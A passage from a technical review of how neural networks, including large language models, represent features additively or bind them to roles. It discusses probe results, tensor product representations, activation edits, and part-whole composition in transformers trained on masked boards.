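These percentages are hard to interpret in absolute terms, and the comparison with the random network is more informative. The researchers kept only the directions that their probes used, then rescaled the data to give every direction equal variance, so that one dominant feature could not inflate the result. But in one of their two-dimensional illustrations, an embedding with no information about the second of two features still scores 56% after rescaling.

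The directions for different features were close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. For two random directions in a 768-dimensional space, a common size for these models, the average would be about 0.03. Training seems to bring the feature directions closer to perpendicular, but not as close as the theorem requires.

The researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on all three datasets. The researchers show this relationship in scatter plots and discuss its direction rather than its strength. The relationship held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

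This result agrees with the theorem, but it comes from comparing existing models, and a better model may do well on both measures for unrelated reasons. The need to handle new combinations may also not be what makes embeddings additive, because ordinary classification can produce additive structure without that pressure. When the researchers optimised embeddings directly, on all the combinations or on a sample of 100,000, the main effects explained at least 70% of the variance in most settings.

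The diversity of the training data also matters. *Beyond Decodability* reports that a linear probe can often read features from vision models trained from scratch even when those features lack an additive structure. The additive structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that performance on new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, not just its quantity.

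These are all vision models. CLIP is the closest in form to a language model, since it scores an image against text vectors much as a language model scores a context against word vectors. The theorem may therefore apply to a language model's output layer, but the measurements do not show that language models have this structure.

### Drawing a dot in a new place

In the two-valued setting, Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that an additive and orthogonal representation is enough for linear classifiers to meet all three requirements. But each of those classifiers reads only one feature. A network usually has to use several features together, and results on tasks that require this are much worse.

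In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld some combinations of features while training variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. Models with more disentangled codes did no better on the withheld combinations than models with entangled ones. Disentanglement made some later tasks easier to learn from few examples, but it was not enough for the harder kinds of generalisation.

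*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) shows how badly such models can fail. One of its tests used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder designed to disentangle features. A classifier given the model's encoding of each image identified the object's shape in 82% of randomly chosen test images, but in none of the images with new combinations of features. There were only three shapes, so guessing would have done better. The classifier must have treated the other features as evidence against the right answer. Results varied widely between features, and accuracy for size fell only from 66% to 62%.

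Such failures could come from the encoder, if it gives new combinations the wrong code, or from whatever uses the code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes. Tonnaer found that an encoder can often give unseen combinations sensible codes even when the decoder draws them poorly.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed the encoder. They gave a convolutional network the coordinates *x* and *y* in separate units, so its input was perfectly factorised, and trained it to draw a blurred dot at that location. The training data left out a square region in the middle of the image, so the network had seen every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but not the combinations in that square.

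When asked for a dot in the missing region, the network drew several dots in the wrong places. Some had the right *x* and others the right *y*. The output was approximately the sum of two blends of training images, one with the requested *x* and one with the requested *y*. A correct dot is bright only where both coordinates match, but the network had learned to brighten the image where either one matched.

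Liang and colleagues also compared how the activations at each layer moved when *x* changed with how they moved when *y* changed. The two directions overlapped more in later layers, and linear probes for the coordinates became less accurate. The task doesn't require this overlap, because moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards change a correct image in perpendicular directions. The researchers attribute the mixing to the network having to fit a training set that has a hole in the middle.

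Their remedy was to make the network represent each coordinate in pixel space, either by changing the architecture and training objective or by choosing suitable training data. Networks trained this way learned from little data to draw dots in the missing region. This might help because, if *x* becomes a vertical stripe and *y* a horizontal one, the dot belongs where they cross, and the same local rule works everywhere in the image.

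### Why some rules extend to new pairs and others do not

A simpler task shows the same problem. A network receives separate codes for colour and shape and has to output a number. It trains on a blue circle, a red circle and a blue star, and the test is a red star. If the network has learned a sum of contributions, its answer for the new pair is

value(red star) = value(red circle) + value(blue star) − value(blue circle)

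Suppose that red is worth 2, a star is worth 1, and blue and circles are worth 0. For a red star, the sum gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, which is correct. Now suppose that red stars and blue circles are worth 1 and the other two pairs are worth 0. The sum gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, but the correct answer is 1. The input is equally well factorised in both cases, but the second rule depends on the combination of colour and shape, so the contributions learned from other pairs do not carry over. The same is true of the masked boards, with their arbitrary tokens.

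Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that kernel models have this limitation. Training these models adjusts only a linear readout from a fixed set of nonlinear features, and very wide neural networks can behave similarly. The theorem assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does when colour and shape have separate codes.

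A kernel model can fit any training data, because its nonlinear features include conjunctions. For two components, its output on a training example is

output = *f*<sub>1</sub>(colour) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(shape) + *f*<sub>12</sub>(colour, shape)

For a new pair, training has set no value for the last term, so only the first two terms remain. Liang and colleagues' misplaced dots have the same form, with one contribution from *x* plus one from *y*, although their network was not a kernel model.

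With more than two components, the model can also use any smaller combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this behaviour "conjunction-wise additive". This lets a kernel model that has learned A > B and B > C infer that A > C, because it can give each item a value and compare the values by subtraction. But if it learns that A and B are equivalent and that B and C are equivalent, it cannot infer that A and C are, because equivalence depends on the pair, like the rule for red stars and blue circles.

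### Failures on rules that do extend

A model can fail on new combinations even when the task is additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied inputs with two components, each standing for a number from −4 to 4, where the target was the sum of the two numbers. In one version, every training pair included a 0, so the model had to work out 3 + 2 from examples such as 3 + 0 and 0 + 2.

Gradient descent tends to spread an answer over all the features that can help produce it. Some of the answer to 3 + 0 therefore goes into the feature for that specific pair, which is no use for 3 + 2. As a result, the model's answers for new pairs are too small by a constant factor:

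factor = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

Here *S* is the share of the representation that each component receives, and *p* is the number of values that appeared in training with every possible partner. Suppose each component has a share of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for their conjunction. With *p* = 1, the factor is 0.67, so the model gives 3.3 for 3 + 2. With *p* = 5, the factor is 0.91. It reaches 1 only if the conjunction has no share. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortfall a "memorization leak".

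The other failure is relying on a shortcut. In a second task, the context determined which of two features gave the correct category. The hardest version withheld every case where the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. Always answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second was right on two-thirds of the remaining examples but wrong on all the withheld cases. Depending on their architecture, kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the withheld cases, even though a correct conjunction-wise additive solution existed. This sensitivity to architecture may help explain why studies of disentanglement have disagreed about its benefits.

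Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in ordinary trained networks whose inputs combined one image for each component. In the addition task, convolutional networks' predictions for new pairs were again too small by a roughly constant factor. Placing the two digits closer together made the networks' representations more conjunctive and the predictions even smaller. Residual networks and vision transformers behaved similarly, though distance had a much weaker effect in the transformers. In the hardest version of the context task, all three types of network did worse than chance.

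Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory assumes fixed features, so it does not show that every network must fail in these ways. They acknowledge that a network that changes its internal features during training might find a rule that no kernel model can express, and they did not test large language models. But their results show that a factorised input is not enough to explain success on new combinations, because later layers can still learn the wrong rule.

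### What kind of data allows both separation and recombination?

Whether a learned rule extends to new combinations also depends on how features combine to produce the data. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interaction Asymmetry* that independence between features is not enough to determine whether the rule extends, because independence concerns how often combinations occur. A network also needs information about what an unseen combination would look like.

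They propose that the parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than the parts of different concepts do. A car can move without changing the structure of the street, but the front half cannot move without the back half if it is to remain a car. Different objects can still interact, for example when one reflects another, but these interactions are simpler.

To make this precise, Brady and colleagues imagine a process that turns groups of hidden variables into an image, with one group for each concept. They define increasing orders of interaction between groups:

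- At order 0, the groups affect different pixels.
- At order 1, they can affect the same pixel, but their contributions add.
- At order 2, a variable from one group can also multiply a variable from another, with a coefficient that is the same everywhere.

The condition is that different concepts interact up to some order, while any way of splitting a single concept in two leaves parts that interact at a higher order. For example, the brightness of one pixel might be

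brightness = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>

The two *p* variables form one concept because they are multiplied together, and the two *q* variables form another for the same reason. If *p*<sub>1</sub> were paired with *q*<sub>1</sub> instead, the products would combine variables from different concepts. The contributions of the two groups are only added, so they can be recombined in the same way as those of colour and shape in the additive task.

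With some further technical assumptions, Brady and colleagues proved that this condition allows a model both to separate the concepts and to handle new combinations of them. The proof covers interactions between concepts up to order 2, and they conjecture that the result extends to higher orders. These guarantees don't cover the blurred dot if *x* and *y* are treated as separate concepts. The dot's brightness is a product of two curved functions, one for each coordinate, so the coordinates interact at every order and, by this standard, are parts of a single concept, location.

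The model also needs restrictions that match the condition on the data. Brady and colleagues trained a transformer-based autoencoder with a limit on the information in its code and a penalty on attention patterns that let concepts interact during decoding. On two sets of synthetic images, it separated objects better than the same type of transformer without the penalty. It also performed about as well as models with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects.

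## Do large language models keep independent features apart?

A sentence mentions several things at once, so a language model has to represent which of them plays which part. A sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", and adding a vector for each position doesn't help:

(cats + subject) + (dogs + object) = (dogs + subject) + (cats + object)

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises wherever arrangement matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. It did not arise on the masked boards because each token belonged to one object and had one place in it. Adding a code for the object to a code for the place therefore left no ambiguity.

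### Multiplying a word by its position

Smolensky's tensor product representation solves the problem by multiplying each filler by its role before adding. McCoy and colleagues use this version:

activation = *W*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …) + *b*

Each *f* is a filler's vector and each *r* is the vector for its role. The product *f* ⊗ *r* is a table of every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. The matrix *W* turns the sum of these tables into a vector of the size the network uses, and *b* is a constant.

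For a small example, leave out the verb, *W* and *b*, and let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). With a semicolon between the rows of each table, the two sentences are now different:

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [2 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 3 3] = [3 1; 4 3]

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [1 0; 3 0] + [2 2; 1 1] = [3 2; 4 1]

To read out the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here it is (1, −1). Taking its dot product with each row of the first table gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is "cats". The second table gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), which is "dogs". The vector (0, 1) reads out the object in the same way. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they are not orthogonal. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026)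 points out that this readout is a linear map, as is a linear probe.

In the theory of hidden factors, the tensor product combines all the factors into a joint belief, so the belief's dimension grows exponentially with the number of factors. A tensor product representation instead multiplies each word only by its own role and adds the results, so ten words fit in a table of the same size as two.

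Words in different roles are therefore factorised. Changing the subject moves the activation within one subspace, changing the object moves it within another, and there is no interaction term between them. But the code multiplies each word by its role, and this interaction encodes which word fills which role.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to test whether trained networks use this scheme. They chose a set of roles, then adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the equation's output was as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They then gave this output to the rest of the network in place of those vectors and counted how often the final answer was still completely correct.

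They first tried it on small networks that learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the equation preserved at least 97% of answers on average for every combination of task and architecture, including transformers. When every letter had the same role, the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order. This version failed on all three tasks but did reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter.

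The next test covered seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop at the end. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The decoder reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from all the layers they tested. It typically gave exact reconstructions of more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the sentences with varied structure.

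Replacing the full stop's vector with the equation's output preserved perfect accuracy on the simple sentences and often raised accuracy on the complex ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the scheme imperfectly and that the equation gives a cleaner version of it. But the equation receives the correct words and roles as input, so it can restore information that the model's vector has partly lost. A high score therefore does not mean that the equation closely matches the vector.

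Zhang and McCoy measured that match directly, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The equation explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which are designed to summarise text in a single vector, but only 60% or more in three ordinary language models. In these sentences, the subject, verb and object determine the whole vector, so its variance consists of their main effects and interactions. The equation adds one term for each word, so it can't represent the interactions. They could therefore account for up to about 40% of the variance in the language models, though some of the unexplained variance may come from an imperfect fit.

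Zhang and McCoy also checked whether changing the subject moved the vector in the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence in ModernBERT, one of the embedding models. The average cosine between these movements was 0.89. This is essentially the parallelism score, and it suggests that ModernBERT encodes the subject in largely, but not perfectly, the same way across sentences.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

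A separate decoder can use information that the language model itself ignores. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test in which GPT-OSS had to produce the answers. They chose six tasks from four domains:

- Arithmetic: problems with one multiplication and one addition, such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- Logic: picking the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- Code: predicting the output of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists.
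- Language: making an active sentence passive, changing its tense from past to present, or turning it into a question.

GPT-OSS solved 76% of the logic problems, 94% of the passive sentences and more than 96% of the problems in every other task. The researchers fitted one equation for each of 25 layers and replaced the vectors of every input token that could vary between prompts. When GPT-OSS wrote its answers using these replacements, its accuracy fell very little. The largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

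In the best equation, each token's vector represents that token and all the tokens before it, so the vector for "doctor" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" also represents "clever". Equations in which each vector represents only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several words.

For arithmetic, the equation has separate terms for −6 and 3 but none for their product. GPT-OSS can therefore still solve the problem without a stored product, presumably by multiplying when it writes the answer. If it normally starts multiplying earlier, the replacement would remove that work, which might explain why arithmetic had the largest drop.

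### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the model's vectors are sums of terms for filler-role pairs, it should be possible to change one term and leave the others alone. To move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, McCoy and colleagues subtract one term and add another:

edited activation = activation − *W*(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + *W*(clever ⊗ object adjective)

GPT-OSS should then respond as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across 31 types of edit, with 100 tests of each, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some of the results were:

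| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

In the arithmetic test, for example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

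These edits are larger than the formula suggests. The vectors of later tokens also contain a term for "clever", so the researchers changed all of those vectors too, in every layer. When they edited only the vectors at the word itself, replacing it with another word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and spread information about its role over other tokens.

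The edits might instead change only a word's place in the sequence, not its grammatical role. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth word to eighth. The first edit moves it from a prepositional phrase to the object of the verb, while the second moves it from the object to a prepositional phrase.

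The correct edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. If only word order mattered, the edit for the other sentence would also work, but it succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons. In the other four, which all involved relative clauses, it succeeded 38% to 61% of the time. Grammatical role therefore matters, but the edits for relative clauses may depend partly on word order.

### Pairs that the equation has never seen

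None of these results rules out a separate, unrelated vector for every pair of word and role, such as "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object". A sum of such vectors would still distinguish the subject from the object, and swapping one vector for another would still work. However, a word's codes in different roles would have no consistent relation to each other.

To test for that relation, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For example, the fitting data might contain "doctor" as an object but never as a subject. The equation then has to predict the code for "doctor" as a subject from its vectors for "doctor" and "subject". This is possible only if the model combines words and roles consistently.

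They compared the results with a demanding baseline, which assumes that the equation handles every familiar pair perfectly but cannot code the *n* missing ones. Placing the *n* leftover words in the *n* empty positions at random would then be right once in *n*! attempts, or half the time for two missing pairs and one time in six for three.

The researchers also checked the test on two artificial networks whose codes they knew. One used a tensor product representation, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. The equation fitted both well on familiar pairs, so a good fit by itself is not evidence of consistent binding. On missing pairs, the equation worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

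For GPT-OSS, the researchers tested examples with two missing pairs. They fitted the equation with and without a penalty that discourages it from using more dimensions than it needs, and chose the penalty's strength on these same examples:

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive sentences | 100% | 100% |
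| Change of tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

Arithmetic was again the weakest case and fell short of the 50% baseline even with the penalty. On separate test examples with different missing pairs, every task except arithmetic did substantially better than the baseline when several pairs were missing.

The penalty mattered even more for the full-stop vectors. In examples with five missing pairs, it raised accuracy from zero to between 86% and 90% in the three models with reported figures. Without the penalty, the equation is flexible enough to fit an unrelated code for each familiar pair, and those codes don't extend to new pairs. The penalty can't create a consistent relation that a model lacks, so the improvement is good evidence that these models have one.

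However, the researchers withheld the pairs only from the equation, not from the language models' training. McCoy and colleagues stress this difference because networks often do badly on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, for example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop consistent codes only for combinations that appeared in its training. As an analogy, they describe a lookup table that gives each word its own vector. Training might give the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" related vectors, but if "queen" never appeared, nothing would put its vector in the right place.

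### How much depends on the choice of roles?

The researchers, not DISCOVER, choose the roles, and they write a program that assigns one to every word. For arithmetic, the roles include whether a number is negative and which operators have appeared so far. For language, they include grammatical positions such as "subject adjective". The equation therefore starts with a correct analysis of the sentence, and its success does not explain how GPT-OSS determines that "clever" describes the doctor.

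A more detailed set of roles can also make the model's representation look richer than it is. If a network recorded only how far each letter was from the start of a list, an equation that also used the distance from the end would still fit perfectly, because the extra information could go unused. In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best set of roles was larger than the best general-purpose set, which recorded only word order. For code, the two sets had 3,771 and 1,329 roles respectively.

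But the number of roles can't explain all the results. In the letter tasks, the two-way positions needed only 21 roles but always did better than a set of 729 roles that described each letter by its neighbours. Counting from the left and from the right each needed six roles, yet counting from the right worked much better for some networks that reversed lists. In the logic task, the best set of roles was slightly smaller than the one that used word order alone.

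The best choice of roles also varies within the same model. For full stops after complex sentences, word order worked better than grammatical roles in all seven models, including GPT-OSS. Word order still worked better when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. When GPT-OSS had to transform sentences itself, grammatical roles worked slightly better. The results therefore support the idea of binding words to roles more strongly than any particular list of roles.

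A successful fit also doesn't show that the model uses the tensor product. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major proposals for binding symbols in vectors are special cases of their equation, so the equation would fit a model that used any of them. They also make no claim about how the network computes its vectors.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, show how much a good fit depends on restricting the equation. They studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Separate linear probes can detect whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, using 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

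Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 directions with combinations of a vector for the square and a vector for its state. If each square has a 64-dimensional vector, this only rewrites the original probes, so it must fit. With 52 dimensions, some sharing between squares is unavoidable, but accuracy was still 99% with 58% of the parameters. A standard low-rank compression of the original probes to the same number of parameters reached only 85%. The squares' vectors also reflected the layout of the board, as about 60% of their nearest neighbours were vectors for adjacent squares.

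This suggests that the 192 directions share real structure. Editing the board through the combined vectors changed the model's predicted moves almost without error, but editing it through the separate probes worked about as well, so these results do not support one description over the other. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a tensor product.

### Separating what a word means from how it is spelled

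Researchers can also look for separate features by starting from the parts of a model that use them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identified token induction heads, which are attention heads that copy exact tokens from earlier text, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word or phrase. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of these heads in Llama-2-7b to extract token and concept information from the model's activations.

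Feucht and colleagues combined the matrices that determine what each head passes on, using the top 80 concept heads to make a "concept lens" and the top 80 token heads to make a "token lens". They then tested analogies such as

Athens − Greece + China = Beijing

The test succeeds if the result is closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. This requires the vector from a country to its capital to be roughly the same for each pair. Accuracy was 47% with the full activations and 80% with the concept lens. The full activations therefore contained a consistent relation between countries and capitals, but other information about the words partly hid it. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

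The lenses are not strict subspaces, because the combined matrices use all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. But keeping only the strongest 256 dimensions of each lens did not reduce accuracy on the selected tasks, so the useful information takes up a much smaller space.

Some relations did not fit the method. Opposites can't work, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back. For forming adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat a control that combined the matrices of every attention head in the model. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "searches". Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because verb endings have more to do with agreement than with meaning.

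The experiment shows that different heads read different information, but it does not establish full independence. Feucht and colleagues did not measure how much the two spaces overlap, nor did they change a word's meaning in the activations to see whether its spelling stayed the same. The plural noun result shows that a single change can appear in both spaces.

### Changing the task, the word or the language

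In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such swaps on three other features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To answer, it has to combine an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language.

To find candidates for these features, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It replaces the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons with 30 million units, each of which responds to few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They then edited the corresponding activity in the original model:

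- Replacing the units for "opposite" with units for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small".
- Replacing the units for "small" with units for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".
- Replacing the units for one language with those for another made it give the same answer in the new language.

The first two edits worked in all three languages, even though the replacement units came from English prompts. When the researchers put the English "synonym" units into the French prompt, the model produced a French synonym. The source and target prompts differed in both operation and language, as a test of independence requires, but the edit changed only the operation.

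However, the three features were also at different tokens or layers. The operand was at the word "small" in early layers, the language was at the final token in the first few layers, and the operation was at the final token in the middle layers. The swaps therefore show that one feature can change without the others changing, but not that the model keeps all three in separate subspaces of the same vector.

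The strength of the edits is another reason for caution. Lindsey and colleagues changed the operation by setting the new units to six times their normal activity, and the answer changed only once the units reached about four times that normal level. Such strong edits may produce activations that never occur naturally. The researchers also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes.

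Sharing between languages is easier to check on a larger scale. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and counted how many units responded to both versions. Units in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while many in the middle layers responded to the same content in different languages. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues found a similar pattern of shared representations and language-specific output in models they trained on different mixtures of languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025).

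Meaning and language are not fully independent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the 27 units that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual in the "small" prompts, 20 were active in English, French and Chinese, but only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages. The units for "large" also tended to have a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones. In this sense English is the model's default, and answers in other languages depend more on units specific to those languages.

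## Did the masked-board transformers build composite objects from their parts?

Ferry and colleagues studied part-whole composition using the larger objects on their masked boards. Each composite consists of four of the 3 × 3 objects, which they call root objects, arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. There were five composites and ten roots, so each root filled two of the twenty places on average. A single visible root therefore often fits more than one composite, but three visible roots usually fit only one.

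Hierarchical construction would form the composite from the codes for its roots, while flat construction would form it directly from the tokens. The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about edits made just before the composite forms:

| Edit | Hierarchical construction | Flat construction |
|---|---|---|
| Change the roots, keep the tokens | Composite lost | Composite survives |
| Keep the roots, remove the tokens | Composite survives | Composite lost |

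Neither result was certain in advance. With only five composites, a network could learn to recognise each one from a few tokens. But to fill gaps in boards without composites, it also needs codes for the roots, and reusing those codes for composites would require little extra.

### Composites appeared only when whole roots were hidden

A network can fill many gaps in a composite without recognising the composite, because if only one token is missing, the other eight tokens of its root are usually enough to infer it. Ferry and colleagues therefore compared networks trained only on scattered gaps with networks also trained with entire roots hidden, one at a time. After training, they tested both kinds of network on boards with one composite, half with a single token masked and half with a whole root masked.

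A linear probe could not distinguish the composites from the codes of networks trained only on scattered gaps, and these networks did not use the composite to fill in a missing root. Probes identified the composite more accurately in the other networks, especially from the tokens of a fully hidden root. Visible tokens of the same composite carried little information about it at any stage, although the codes for roots appeared in visible tokens too.

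This suggests that a network trained to fill gaps learns to represent a whole only if the whole helps it fill gaps that local context can't. It was not enough for a composite to recur in the data, since both kinds of network saw the same kinds of composite.

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat an image as the product of hidden variables at several levels, with general properties such as shape above details such as texture. They prove that for any mask there is a smallest set of hidden variables accounting for everything the masked and visible parts share. Under their assumptions, learning to reconstruct the masked part recovers this set. On the boards, a single masked token is linked to its neighbours through their root, but a fully masked root is linked to the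 rest of the object only through the composite.

The theory does not strictly cover the boards, because it assumes that each variable determines the ones above it, whereas a token on the boards can belong to several roots. It predicts that masking too much is as bad as masking too little, because when too much is hidden, the visible part no longer reflects the higher-level variables. Kong and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs with 90% of the image masked learned low-level representations similar to those of networks trained with 10% masked.

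Hiding whole objects can also improve a network's reasoning. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict how interacting objects move in videos, using an encoder that had already given each object its own code. When no objects were hidden during training, a system that used the network's predictions answered 47.7% of counterfactual questions correctly. Hiding one or two objects raised this to about 50%, and hiding four raised it to 68.8%. The gain concerns interactions between objects, so it supports the point about masking but does not show that the network represented a larger whole.

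### From the visible roots to the missing one

Ferry and colleagues compare the network's computation to the compression and reconstruction in an autoencoder. For a composite with one root hidden, their account has four steps:

1. The first attention layer gives each visible token a code for its root.
2. The second attention layer combines these codes into a code for the composite in the hidden tokens.
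3. Later layers use the composite, and the gap's place in it, to determine the missing root.
4. They use the missing root, and each token's place in it, to determine the tokens.

The probe results fit this order. In visible tokens, probes could read the root perfectly from the first attention layer onward. In hidden tokens, they could read the root only later, and the composite from the second attention layer onward. The researchers had outlined a composite code shared by visible and hidden tokens, but found it mainly in the hidden ones.

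Transformers trained on other hierarchical data show a similar progression. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) describes networks that filled in masked tokens in sequences generated by a branching tree. Probes at each layer accurately recovered a token's ancestors up to the corresponding level of the tree, but were less accurate for higher ancestors. Hierarchical construction would produce this order, but the order alone does not rule out flat construction.

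On the boards, even a successful composite probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the second attention layer skipped the composite and wrote only the missing root and its place in the grid. Each of the other four composites has a one-in-ten chance of having the same root in the same place. Someone who knew the root and its place could therefore name the composite correctly, on average, with probability

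(1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) / (5 × 0.1) = 0.82

Random guessing would be right only 20% of the time, so high probe accuracy could come from information about the missing part, even if the model has no separate code for the whole.

An intervention provides better evidence. Suppose composite A contains roots a, b, c and d, and composite B contains e, f, g and h in the same places. Ferry and colleagues hid root a. In all nine hidden tokens, they then set the units that coded for composite A to their average values for composite B. If those units represent the composite, the network should fill the gap with e. The swap worked at the second attention layer's update, where it had a larger effect than swapping random units. At later stages, probes could still decode the composite, but the swap had little or no effect.

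How much this shows depends on which boards were averaged. If each of B's roots was missing from some of them, the edit supplied the composite, and the network had to compute e from the gap's position. If e was missing from all of them, the edit may have supplied e itself. Swapping several units at once also does not rule out a misleading result from a normally idle pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can also happen in subspaces of more than one dimension.

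### Changing the roots while keeping the tokens

Ferry and colleagues tested whether the composite depends on the roots by replacing each visible token's root code with the code for another root just before the second attention layer. They used the single-direction method from their object swaps. After the edit, probes could still decode the token's identity but not its original root. The edit could not affect a token's position on the board, because the network receives position separately at every layer.

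After the edits, the hidden tokens failed to develop the correct composite code. A probe trained on normal activations could read the composite without the edits, but had low accuracy with them. This happened in all four training runs examined. A flat network should still have formed the composite if the edits left intact everything it would use.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the activation of every visible object token with the average activation for its root, so that all nine tokens of a root had the same vector. The probe could still read the composite from the hidden tokens at the next stage, again in all four runs. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the root codes are sufficient to produce the composite.

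In a control that used averages for the wrong roots, the correct composite did not form. The hidden tokens had already received some information in the first attention layer, but this result shows that it was not enough to produce the composite by itself. The control can't distinguish hierarchical from flat construction. An average for the wrong root also contains information about the wrong tokens, so the composite would be lost under either hypothesis.

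A more informative control would replace the three visible roots of one composite with those of another. If the network builds composites from roots, the second composite should appear. That would show that the edit had meaningfully changed the computation's input, rather than merely disrupting the computation.

### What an average keeps

The sufficiency test assumes that averaging removes the tokens' identities. Averaging does remove their arrangement, but the average can still indicate how often each token occurs in a root. If a third of the root's tokens are token 14, then a third of the average comes from activations that encode token 14.

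*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) shows how to recover each word and its weight from an average of word vectors. When the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent, this only requires solving a system of linear equations. The boards have ten object tokens and the activations have 64 dimensions, which is more than enough for the average to preserve the exact counts. Activations in the middle of the network also contain other information, which could make the counts harder to recover but would not necessarily remove them.

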